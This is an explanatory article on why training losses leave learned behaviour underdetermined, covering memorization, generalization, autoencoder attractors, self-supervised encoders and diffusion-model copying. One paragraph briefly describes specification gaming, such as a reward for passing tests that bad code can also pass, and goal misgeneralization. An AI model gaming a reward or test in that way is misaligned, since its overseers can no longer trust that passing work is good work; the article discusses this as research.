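# What training losses reward and what neural networks learn: memorization, generalization and the inference to goals

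## What a training loss fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train one, engineers choose a training loss, a number computed from the network's outputs on a collection of examples, and run a procedure that changes the weights to lower it. The loss therefore fixes what counts as good performance on those examples. How the network behaves on other inputs also depends on other factors, which machine-learning researchers have long tried to identify. Some networks store their training examples and reproduce them, while many others learn a pattern that also holds for new examples. AI safety researchers ask a related question about how much one can infer about the goals a system will pursue from the loss or reward used to train it.

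### How training works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, with weights as the strengths of the connections. An image enters as a list of pixel values, each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. During training, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones faces, without anyone programming these features in.

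The standard training procedure is gradient descent. For each weight, a computer calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In the usual version, stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small random batch of examples. Researchers keep some examples out of training, called held-out or test examples, and use the network's error on them to estimate how it will do on new cases from the same source. Good performance on new examples is called generalization.

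Self-supervised learning, imitation learning and reinforcement learning differ in where the training target comes from. In self-supervised learning, it comes from the data. Engineers hide the next word of a text or add noise to an image, and the network has to restore the original. In imitation learning, the target is a demonstrator's recorded action, such as a driver's turn of the wheel. Reinforcement learning has no recorded answer. The network acts as a policy, the rule that picks an agent's actions, and a score called the reward determines how strongly training reinforces each action the agent tried.

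### Why a copy of the training set scores perfectly

A program that stores every training input and its target in a table can look up each input and return the target, so its training loss is zero. If the same input occurs with several targets, no program can reach zero, but a table that returns the targets in their recorded proportions does as well as any. Such a table is an exact minimizer, a function with the lowest possible loss on the training set. It has no answer for inputs outside the table, and adding any answer for them would leave the training loss unchanged.

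A network can act as such a table with surprisingly few weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can match any targets for any *n* distinct examples of *d* numbers each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line as *n* separate points and gives each point a unit whose output is zero up to a threshold just before that point and rises steadily after it. Only one unit is active at the first point, two at the second, and so on, so the output weights can be set one after another to make each new point match its target. For 50,000 color images of 28 by 28 pixels, this comes to about 102,000 weights. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on such images had between 1.2 and 1.7 million.

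### Shortfalls, ties and misstated aims

A training loss does not fully determine what a network learns, for two reasons. First, training stops before the network reaches an exact minimizer. Second, many different functions score equally well, and the loss gives no reason to prefer any of them.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the standard division of the gap between a trained network and the best possible function on new data into three errors. Approximation error arises when the architecture cannot express the best function, estimation error when a finite sample misrepresents its source, and optimization error when training stops short of the best weights for that sample. The paper treats all three as zero or more and concludes that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective exactly. That conclusion is sound for realistic cases, but optimization error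 can be negative when it is measured on new data, as it is in the paper, because a network that stops training early can do better on new data than the exact minimizer of its training loss. For example, in image generators that learn to remove noise, the exact minimizer produces near-copies of the training images, so these generators are useful because they fall short of it.

A model with two weights can fit its training data in more than one way. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the inputs (1, 1) and the target 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give exactly 2, but on the new input (1, 0) they give 2, 0 and 1. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), because every step changes both weights by the same amount. Of all the solutions that fit the example, this one has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang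 and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent also arrives at the smallest-norm solution for any linear model with at least as many weights as examples, if it starts from zero and fits the data.

The inductive bias of training is whatever makes it favor one solution over others that score as well or better on the loss. Many theorists describe the bias of neural networks as a preference for simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this explains less than it seems to. A theorem in classical learning theory links simplicity to generalization, but it concerns the simplicity of the whole class of models that a procedure can return. The less flexible the class, the closer training error stays to error on new data. They know of no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. The rule of preferring the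 solution with the smallest norm illustrates the difficulty, because a smaller norm does not always mean lower test error. When Zhang and colleagues changed the preprocessing in a test on handwritten digits, the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

A loss can also misstate what its designers wanted, which is a separate problem from the two gaps. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that failed on insects against unusual backgrounds because it had learned to associate foliage with insects. Suppose every insect in the training photographs sits on a leaf. "Insect" and "leaf" then tie, even though every label is correct. If the network also gets some training photographs wrong, it has a shortfall. If the labelers counted spiders as insects, the loss is wrong, and even a network that had no shortfall and generalized as intended would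 call spiders insects.

Safety researchers make a similar distinction for systems with goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes specification gaming to a flawed specification, such as a reward for passing tests that bad code can also pass. It attributes goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise holds that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the goal is perfectly specified. However, it calls under-specification a common cause of *mis*specification. This is confusing because a loss can be right about every training example and still leave several goals that fit equally well.

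### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested how far these possibilities apply to networks that people use. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the labels of its 50,000 training images with random ones. The images, the architectures and the training settings stayed the same. The new labels were unrelated to the images, and each image kept its label throughout training, so a network could learn the labels only one by one. Guessing would score 10% on the test images.

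| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.34% or higher | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

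In these runs, which used no regularizers (add-ons that discourage overfitting), the network with one hidden layer also reached 100% on the true labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on test images, close to chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 59.80%. The networks even fitted images of pure random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, storing both pattern and noise in the same weights, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

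The small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on both true and random labels, but its test accuracy was about 86% with true labels and 10% with random ones. Its size and training accuracy were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that an inflexible set of functions could not have fitted the random labels, which counts against an older explanation that gradient descent reaches only a small, inflexible part of what an architecture can express. Regularizers do not provide the missing explanation either, since cropping the training images and penalizing large weights raised Inception's test accuracy with true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

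The experiment shows that the networks can memorize random labels. This doesn't mean that they learn true labels only by memorizing them. Even networks trained on random labels learn more than which label goes with which image. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that their weights come to align with the main directions of variation in the images, which can speed up or improve later training on other images.

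### Three measures of memorization

Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all has memorized them. Ordinary data contain both general patterns and accidental details, so researchers need a way to separate the two. Memorization here means keeping information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern provides. Researchers usually measure it by copied outputs, the gap between training and test loss, or the number of bits a network stores about an example.

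To look for copies in a language model, a researcher gives it the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. A model can also produce a match without having memorized the passage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that a model can correctly answer a sum it never saw. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such false positives occur. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 from entries dated after its training. For continuations of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), the match rate was 7.54% on the training passages and 1.84% on the newer ones, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the matches on training passages were therefore not evidence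 of memorization. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

The loss gap is the difference between a network's loss on examples it trained on and its loss on other examples. Membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a given text was in the training set, can apply this comparison to single examples. The average gap can miss a great deal of memorization. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found that larger language models memorize a larger portion of their data before they begin to overfit.

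Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits. The higher the probability a model assigns to a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text, so a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ corresponds to 60 bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the general pattern. If the reference needs 100 bits for a text and the trained model needs 60, the trained model holds 40 bits of what they call unintended memorization. The same approach gives a network's capacity, the most information about arbitrary data that it can store. On real text, the result depends on the choice of reference, because nobody has a perfect model of the general pattern.

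Different measures of memorization can give different results for the same network. In some of Morris and colleagues' models, membership inference reached a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, while the rate of exact copying was zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues counted 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized by comparison with a newer book by the same author, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. The measure also affects when a string counts as memorized. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) followed three strings of an artificial language through training. With a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string counted as memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. When they instead compared the loss on each string with that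 of a model trained without it, the order reversed, because a frequent string shares more of its structure with the others and a model can predict it well without having seen it.

Morris and colleagues conclude that reproducing a text does not by itself prove memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that it is good evidence once a researcher has calibrated it against comparable unseen text, and that supposedly unseen text often contains near-duplicates of training data. Both sides compare a model with a baseline for what it could predict without the example, so their dispute is narrower than it sounds. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private data in language models, treats the common memorization scores as versions of this comparison that differ in their baseline and decision rule. A reader needs to know both to interpret a score.

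### Novelty and fidelity

A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new images, as the Inception network did. An image generator that fits its training data perfectly can fail, because its task is to make something new. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) therefore splits generalization into novelty, which means that the outputs are not copies of training examples, and fidelity, which means that they are of good quality and match the distribution of the real data. A generator generalizes when it has both. Pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and copies of the training images have high fidelity but no novelty.

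The usual comparison of training and test performance can fail to detect that a generator is copying its training images. Marion and Wu trained a generator on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images until it went from producing new pictures to producing near-copies. Throughout, they measured how far its output as a whole was from the training images and from a set of test images. The two distances stayed almost equal, because both sets come from the same source and lie so close together that output near one is also near the other. The test loss did reflect the change, but it is a poor guide to how good the pictures look. To detect copying directly, they had to compare each generated image with the training images and count those that were too similar.

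## Autoencoders trained to reproduce their input

An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. The loss is the squared difference between each output pixel and the matching input pixel, summed over the training images. Engineers usually want the code more than the output image, so they often make the code much shorter than the image, which creates a bottleneck, or add noise to the input and train the network to return the clean original. Without such restrictions, a network can reach zero loss in many ways, which makes autoencoders convenient for studying which solution training favors.

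### Two perfect solutions for one image

Suppose that images have two pixels and that the training set is the single image (1, 1). The identity function, which returns its input, has a loss of zero. So does a constant function that always returns (1, 1), although the two functions give different outputs for every other image.

A single linear layer, in which each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixels, usually learns neither the identity function nor a constant function when trained on one image. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) showed why in *Identity Crisis*. Each step of gradient descent changes an output pixel's weights by a multiple of the training image, so training affects only how the layer responds to the part of an input that is proportional to that image. Given a new image, the trained layer reproduces that part exactly and passes the rest, which is perpendicular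 to the training image, through its random starting weights.

For the new image (1, 0), the two parts are (0.5, 0.5) and the perpendicular part (0.5, −0.5). If all weights start at zero, the perpendicular part vanishes and the output is (0.5, 0.5). If the weights instead start at 0.2 and −0.4 for the first output pixel and at 0.6 and 0.1 for the second, the perpendicular part becomes (0.3, 0.25) and the output is (0.8, 0.75).

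| Solution | Output for (1, 1) | Training loss | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity function | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Constant function | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Linear layer, weights start at zero | (1, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Linear layer, weights start at the values above | (1, 1) | 0 | (0.8, 0.75) |

### How depth and architecture break the tie

Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on real networks. They trained each one on a single 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7, then gave it other digits, pictures of clothing and simple patterns. The networks reproduced the 7 perfectly but differed widely on everything else. In a fully connected network, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Shallow networks of this kind returned near-random noise for unfamiliar images, as the formula for one layer predicts, while deeper ones returned the 7 whatever the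 input.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of an image. Here, networks of up to five layers learned the identity, reproducing new images fairly accurately apart from some errors at the borders. Deeper networks behaved like edge detectors, and at 20 layers they output a 7 for every input. In a single-layer network, a 5 by 5 filter has only 25 weights, while a 28 by 28 image contains 784 patches, each with its own target pixel. If the patches are varied enough, only the identity fits them all, so one image is enough to determine the filter. This guarantee does not extend to deeper networks, which can express many more functions.

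The number of weights does not explain the pattern. A five-layer convolutional network with 1,024 channels, and about 25 million weights in each middle layer, still learned the identity. A five-layer network with three channels often lost the center of new images, although it reproduced the training image correctly. In fully connected networks made only of linear layers, adding layers does not change which functions the network can express, provided no layer is narrower than the input. Yet the outputs of the deeper linear networks were strongly biased toward the training image, so depth must have changed which solution gradient descent reached.

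More data helped some architectures but not others. After training on 60,000 digits, a 20-layer convolutional network came close to computing the identity function, even on images that were not digits. A 10-layer fully connected network and a single linear layer reproduced new digits well but failed on other kinds of image. Testing only on held-out digits would not have revealed this difference.

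### Attractors

An autoencoder's output has the same form as its input, so a researcher can feed the output back in repeatedly. An image that comes out unchanged is a fixed point. A fixed point is an attractor if all images close enough to it converge to it under this process. The starting images that converge to an attractor form its basin of attraction.

For an image with one pixel, the slope of the function near a fixed point determines whether that point is an attractor. If a function returns 3 for the input 3 and has a slope of 0.5 nearby, applying it repeatedly to 3.4 gives 3.2, then 3.1, and so on toward 3. With a slope of 2, starting at 3.1 gives 3.2, then 3.4, moving further from 3. For whole images, the slope is replaced by the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value,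 the fixed point is an attractor. They all equal 1 for the identity function, which leaves every image unchanged, and 0 for the constant function, which maps every image to the training image in one step.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained an autoencoder with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 small photographs until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸ or less. The eigenvalue test showed that all 500 were attractors. Applying the network repeatedly also restored many training images from damaged versions, although some damaged images led to a different, similar-looking training image. The researchers found no other attractors when they started from 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of random noise. Some of their other networks had attractors that were not training images.

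A perfect fit makes every training image a fixed point, but not necessarily an attractor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer and one training image, infinitely many weight settings reproduce the image without making it an attractor. The attractors therefore result from training, and they became more common as networks grew. In networks 512 units wide, trained on 100 handwritten digits, the number of digits stored as attractors rose from 0 with one hidden layer to 12 at depth 6, 49 at depth 16 and 99 at depth 31.

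It is less clear why this happens with many images. The proof that gradient descent creates an attractor covers only one training image and specially chosen starting weights. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) analyzed very wide networks and found that, with several examples, whether attractors form also depends on the size of the inputs, so the result for one example cannot explain what happens with several.

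An autoencoder can store its training images in this way and still have low error on new ones. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, proved that for any training set there is a two-layer autoencoder that reproduces new images with arbitrarily small error and has every training image as an attractor. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, but the 2019 experiments include a similar case. Given a new digit, an autoencoder that had stored 2,000 training digits could return it almost unchanged after one pass, but return a training digit after its output was fed back in many times.

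Zhang and colleagues call it memorization when an autoencoder learns a constant function and generalization when it learns the identity function. Radhakrishnan and colleagues object that the identity function reproduces every image without error but requires no training. They suggest that an autoencoder might instead count as generalizing if it can restore damaged training examples. But a network can do that by storing its training set, so their proposal does not settle what an autoencoder ought to learn.

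### Attractors that are not copies

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) treat stored training images as one kind of attractor among several. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, they applied the decoding and encoding steps repeatedly to the latent code instead of the image. They trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on three standard image sets, with codes of between 2 and 512 numbers, and measured how closely each decoded attractor resembled its nearest training image. The networks with the shortest codes, from 2 to 16 numbers, showed the strongest resemblance and also did worst on new images.

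The earlier finding that larger networks store more, which this result appears to reverse, concerns different conditions. Those networks had ample capacity and fitted their training images almost exactly, while a code of two numbers is too small to allow that. The resemblance score is also a loose measure, because a typical 7 resembles some training 7 even if the network has kept nothing specific to that image, and the score includes no comparison with unseen images. The result for short codes is therefore weak evidence of memorization, if memorization means storing information beyond the general pattern.

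Fumero and colleagues also followed an autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers through training. At first, all starting points led to a single attractor. The number of attractors then grew, while the attractors became less similar to training images and the error on new images fell. In the large pretrained autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, they computed 4,096 attractors from random noise and used them as building blocks to reconstruct images from six collections, including medical and satellite pictures. The error was lower than with random building blocks, which suggests that the attractors contain general information about images, though random blocks are a weak baseline.

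The amount of training data also affects what related models learn. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer denoising autoencoder on photographs of faces. With 5 faces, its weights contained the photographs, and with 10,000 they captured statistics of the whole collection. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar shift in text generators that work by denoising. As the training set grows, the basins around training texts shrink and those around unseen texts expand, until the two kinds of basins are indistinguishable.

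### Image encoders trained without labels

An autoencoder's loss rewards copying the input, but many image encoders have no decoder and never have to reproduce anything. In the self-supervised methods discussed here, a computer takes two random crops of an image, and the loss rewards the encoder for giving them similar embeddings, the lists of numbers it outputs. The encoder could do this perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, so a method needs some way to prevent that. SimCLR, for example, also pushes the embeddings of different images apart.

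Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, found that such encoders can still memorize individual images. They split ImageNet into three separate sets and trained one encoder on the first set and a reference encoder on the second. They took a crop that contained only background, such as a patch of water, from an image in the first set. They then found the images in the third set whose embeddings were closest to the crop's, and used the labels of those images to guess the object in the foreground of the original image.

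Some guesses succeed without memorization, because water often surrounds waterbirds. The reference encoder never saw the image, so it shows how often such general associations are enough to guess correctly. If only the first encoder leads to the right answer, such as a black swan, it has probably stored something about that photograph.

For an encoder trained with the VICReg method, nearly 95% of the guesses were right among the 1% of images on which the test was most confident. After 1,000 passes through the data, the first encoder alone gave the right answer for more than 15% of images in the whole training set. The reference alone was right for less than 5%, which indicates how often this happens by chance. Meehan and colleagues conclude that the encoder had memorized at least 10% of its training images.

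They also computed a déjà vu score, the gap in accuracy between the two encoders when each is scored on the fifth of images where it was most confident. The score rose from under 10 percentage points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. The usual check for overfitting is to train a simple classifier on the embeddings and compare its accuracy on training and test images. The gap between training and test accuracy changed by only a few points over the same period.

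Memorization varied widely with the training method. VICReg and a similar method, Barlow Twins, scored above 30, compared with 10.0 for SimCLR, 8.0 for BYOL and 8.9 for a network trained with labels. Classifiers built on the VICReg, Barlow Twins and SimCLR encoders all reached a test accuracy of about 54% or 55%, so useful embeddings did not require as much memorization as VICReg and Barlow Twins showed.

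One likely reason for the memorization is that the loss is lower when a patch of water and the swan beside it have similar embeddings. An encoder can reduce the loss somewhat by associating water with waterbirds in general, and linking that particular patch to that particular swan can reduce it further. Meehan and colleagues do not claim to know why the effect is much stronger with some methods. Most of their figures come from the encoder's last few layers, which users normally remove. Without those layers the score fell considerably, although the researchers could still reconstruct some training images.

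The original test requires two encoders, which makes it impractical for large public models. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced the reference encoder with a simpler classifier trained to guess the foreground from the background. Their test confirmed that VICReg and Barlow Twins memorize more than DINO. It also showed that public versions of all three, trained on all of ImageNet, memorize less than versions trained on 300,000 of its images.

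Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that the larger training set explains the lower scores. But Meehan and colleagues had found almost no change between 100,000 and 500,000 images when they kept the number of passes fixed. The public models may differ from the smaller ones in other ways besides the amount of data, so the comparison does not show whether the larger training set is the reason. Both tests are more reliable for totals than for single images, because different reference models agreed only about 40% of the time on which foregrounds one could guess from general associations.

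What an encoder memorizes depends on what its loss trains it to match. *Captured by Captions* (2025) compared a DINO encoder with an image encoder of the same architecture from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP's encoder memorized less by a measure designed for self-supervised encoders, and only 47 of 500 memorized images were common to both. Encoders trained on images alone tend to memorize unusual pictures, while CLIP can memorize an ordinary picture if its caption is unusual or wrong.

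## Image generators trained to remove noise

A diffusion model uses a denoising autoencoder to make new images. During training, a computer adds random noise of varying strength to images, and the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the clean original. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network to estimate a clean image. It then moves part of the way toward that estimate, lowers the noise level and repeats until no noise remains. Stable Diffusion and DALL·E are well-known examples.

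A generator that used the exact minimizer of this loss would only copy its training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) therefore ask how networks can fall short of the minimizer in a way that produces so many sensible pictures.

### The exact minimizer of the denoising loss

Suppose a noisy image *y* could have come from any of several training images. If the loss is squared error, the best single answer is the average of the possible originals, each weighted by its probability given *y*. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and no repeated training images, the probability of the training image xᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), where ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two images. As Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, the minimizer is therefore

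f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

Gaussian noise can turn any image into any other with some tiny probability, so the formula gives one best answer for every possible input. By contrast, many functions can minimize a classifier's loss equally well. This difference matters less in practice, because inputs far from all the noisy training images are so rare in training that wrong answers on them add almost nothing to the loss.

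Suppose that images have one pixel, the training points are −1 and +1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noisy input is 0.2. The point +1 is closer to the input, so its weight is about 85 times that of −1. The minimizer's output simplifies to tanh(y/σ²), which is tanh(0.2/0.09), or about 0.98. But if the two points are a sample from data spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the right answer is about 0.20, because the possible originals lie almost evenly on both sides of the input.

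The two answers lead to different generated images. In a simple version of the sampling procedure, each time the noise level is halved, the current point moves halfway to the network's estimate. With the exact minimizer, the point goes from 0.2 to 0.59, then 0.79 and 0.90, and ends at the training point +1. With the right answer for uniform data, it stays near 0.20, a value not in the training set.

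The same thing happens with full-size images. At high noise, all the weights are nearly equal, and the minimizer returns roughly the average of the whole training set. Kamb and Ganguli explain that as the noise falls, the closer the current image is to a training image, the more weight that training image receives, which pulls the current image still closer. One training image soon has nearly all the weight, and the process ends at that image.

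### When trained networks copy

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested when real networks behave like this minimizer. It counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A standard diffusion model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs made no copies among 10,000 generated images at any point in training. Copies appeared when the model was trained on 5,000 or 2,000 photographs. More than 90% of generated images were copies when it was trained on 1,000 photographs with ten times the usual number of passes through the data.

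Gu and colleagues then looked for the largest training set at which about 90% of the output was still copied. This size was about 1,000 images at the normal resolution of 32 by 32 pixels and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised the size from about 1,000 to about 5,000. Making the network deeper raised it at first and then lowered it.

Many diffusion models receive a label with each training image so that users can later ask for a certain kind of picture. Unexpectedly, when Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, more than 65% of the generated images were copies. The labels carried no information about the images but still divided them into groups. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) point out in *Beyond Sample Copying* that, given a label, the exact minimizer averages only over the training images with that label. Many different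 labels can thus turn one large training set into many small ones, which is a likely reason for the copying.

A network that copies training images can still differ considerably from the exact minimizer. Dodson and colleagues compared the two on the same 1,000 photographs. They added noise to test images and measured how often a single denoising step returned a near-copy of a training image. The minimizer's rate approached 100% at low noise. The trained network's rate peaked at about 26% at middle noise levels and was close to zero at low ones, even though 92.2% of the images it generated from scratch were copies.

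To find out which noise levels mattered for copying, they combined this network with one trained on all 50,000 photographs. One network did most of the denoising, and the other replaced it for part of the noise range. The table gives the share of copies among 256 generated images.

| Main network | No swap | Swap at high noise | Swap at middle noise | Swap at low noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1,000 images | 92.2% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
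| Trained on 50,000 images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% |

Only the middle range of noise levels made a difference. When Dodson and colleagues trained the network less on this range, it copied substantially less and maintained its image quality. They explain that at high noise the minimizer depends mainly on coarse statistics, which are similar for any sample of photographs. At low noise, the noisy training images stay so close to their originals that training on them hardly affects the network's outputs for other images. In the middle range, the minimizer already favors single training images, and their noisy versions cover enough of the space to influence the network's outputs for new inputs.

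### Two training times

Whether a network copies its training images also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 gray pixels. The main network had 4 million weights. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. They also counted copies using Gu and colleagues' one-third rule.

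Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. The network began copying training images after roughly 300 steps per image in the set, so a larger set left a longer period in which it produced good new faces. With 1,024 faces, none of the output was copied at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% was at 1.62 million. With 32,768 faces, the loss on test images was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps. Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic can do the reverse, memorizing first and generalizing much later.

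Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time before copying grew in proportion to the size of the training set even when every image was repeated equally often. If each step uses 512 images, then after a given number of steps a network has seen each image in a small set more often than each image in a large one, which could have explained the delay. They removed this difference by training on sets of 128 to 512 faces and using the whole set at every step.

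Their own explanation is that networks learn smooth functions before jagged ones. In the one-pixel example, the right answer for uniform data is close to a straight line, while the exact minimizer rises steeply from −1 to +1. With more training points and low noise, the minimizer becomes a staircase that follows the line in many small steps. Gradient descent finds the overall slope quickly but takes much longer to reproduce the steps, which depend on the particular training points.

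Bonnaire and colleagues derived this pattern for a simplified network with a fixed random first layer, trained on Gaussian data. In this network the loss is quadratic in the remaining weights, and gradient descent reduces the error along each direction at its own speed. Along a direction with curvature λ, the error shrinks like exp(−λτ) with training time τ, so learning takes a time of about 1/λ. When the network is much larger than the training set, the relevant curvatures fall into two groups, steep and shallow. Learning along the steep directions lowers both the training and test losses in a time that does not depend on the number of examples, while learning along the shallow ones lowers only the training loss and takes a time proportional to the number of examples.

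Bonnaire and colleagues distinguish three regimes for a network of a given size. With very few training images, the network starts copying them before its output is any good. Their measurements suggest that copying and good output would begin at the same time with a little over 300 faces. With more images, the network generates good new pictures for a while and copies only if training continues for too long. They call this protection dynamical regularization. Above a second, larger number of images, the network cannot represent the exact minimizer of the training loss and does not copy however long it trains. They call this architectural regularization.

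The face experiments used networks of 1 to 16 million weights and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Most developers of diffusion models instead use the Adam optimizer, which produced the same two stages in far fewer steps on artificial data. Doubling the width of the face networks halved the time to reach each stage, so wider networks still had a period of generating good new images, but it was shorter.

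### Larger models and a second descent

Marion and Wu extended these tests to color photographs and larger networks. They trained models of 3 to 201 million weights on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 2,048 to 16,384 images and again found that the time before copying grew in proportion to the size of the training set. Larger models began to copy sooner but produced better images before that point. More data delayed copying and improved the images. A larger model and a smaller training set both raise the ratio of model size to data, but they had opposite effects on image quality, so that ratio alone can't explain the results.

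Marion and Wu had expected the distance between generated and real images to fall until copying began and then to rise, but it fell, rose and fell again. Overfitting in the usual sense cannot explain this, because the distances to the training images and to the test images moved together. They suspected that the network was learning coarse and fine features at different speeds, but they found no meaningful pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They did not see the second fall in similar experiments on ImageNet, although they noticed it in Bonnaire and colleagues' results on faces. Its cause is unknown, and it may not occur in larger systems.

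Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best images a model produced before it began to copy. Developers who stop training early therefore still have to choose these settings carefully, because the images from a model that does not copy can range from poor to very good.

### Is the absence of copying explained?

Diffusion models rarely copy their training images in large-scale use, and Marion and Wu consider the reason "largely resolved". The training time before a model starts copying grows with the size of the training set, and developers of large models stop training long before that point. Two other explanations concern what a network can store and which solutions training can reach.

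According to the capacity account, a network with limited capacity can match the exact minimizer only if the training set is small enough, and otherwise a more general solution gives it a lower loss. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, trained networks of about 7 to 83 million weights on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet pictures. For each pairing of network size and training-set size, they trained four networks on separately drawn sets and estimated how much information a generated image gives about which network made it. This is high for copies of training pictures and close to zero for images that any of the networks could have made. Larger networks continued to copy at larger training-set sizes, as the account predicts. Copying faded gradually, over more than a tenfold range of set sizes. Just above that range,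 the images were new but blurred, and they became realistic only with more data.

The learning-rate account relies on the fact that gradient descent can't settle in a minimum that is too sharply curved for its learning rate. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights move away from the minimum. The exact minimizer of the denoising loss usually lies in a sharply curved minimum, so a high learning rate can keep training from reaching it. Marion and Wu's results partly agree. Once they adjusted for the larger steps, they found that higher learning rates delayed copying. But the theory describes where training ends, and the main benefit they observed, better images, appeared earlier in training.

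These accounts are compatible, since a network may have enough capacity to copy and still not train long enough to do so. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that training time is the central factor, because models in which all the other influences are present also shift away from copying as the amount of data increases. Marion and Wu add that models in everyday use have the capacity to memorize their training sets. However, their evidence comes from experiments with thousands of images, and they acknowledge that some findings may not carry over to larger scales.

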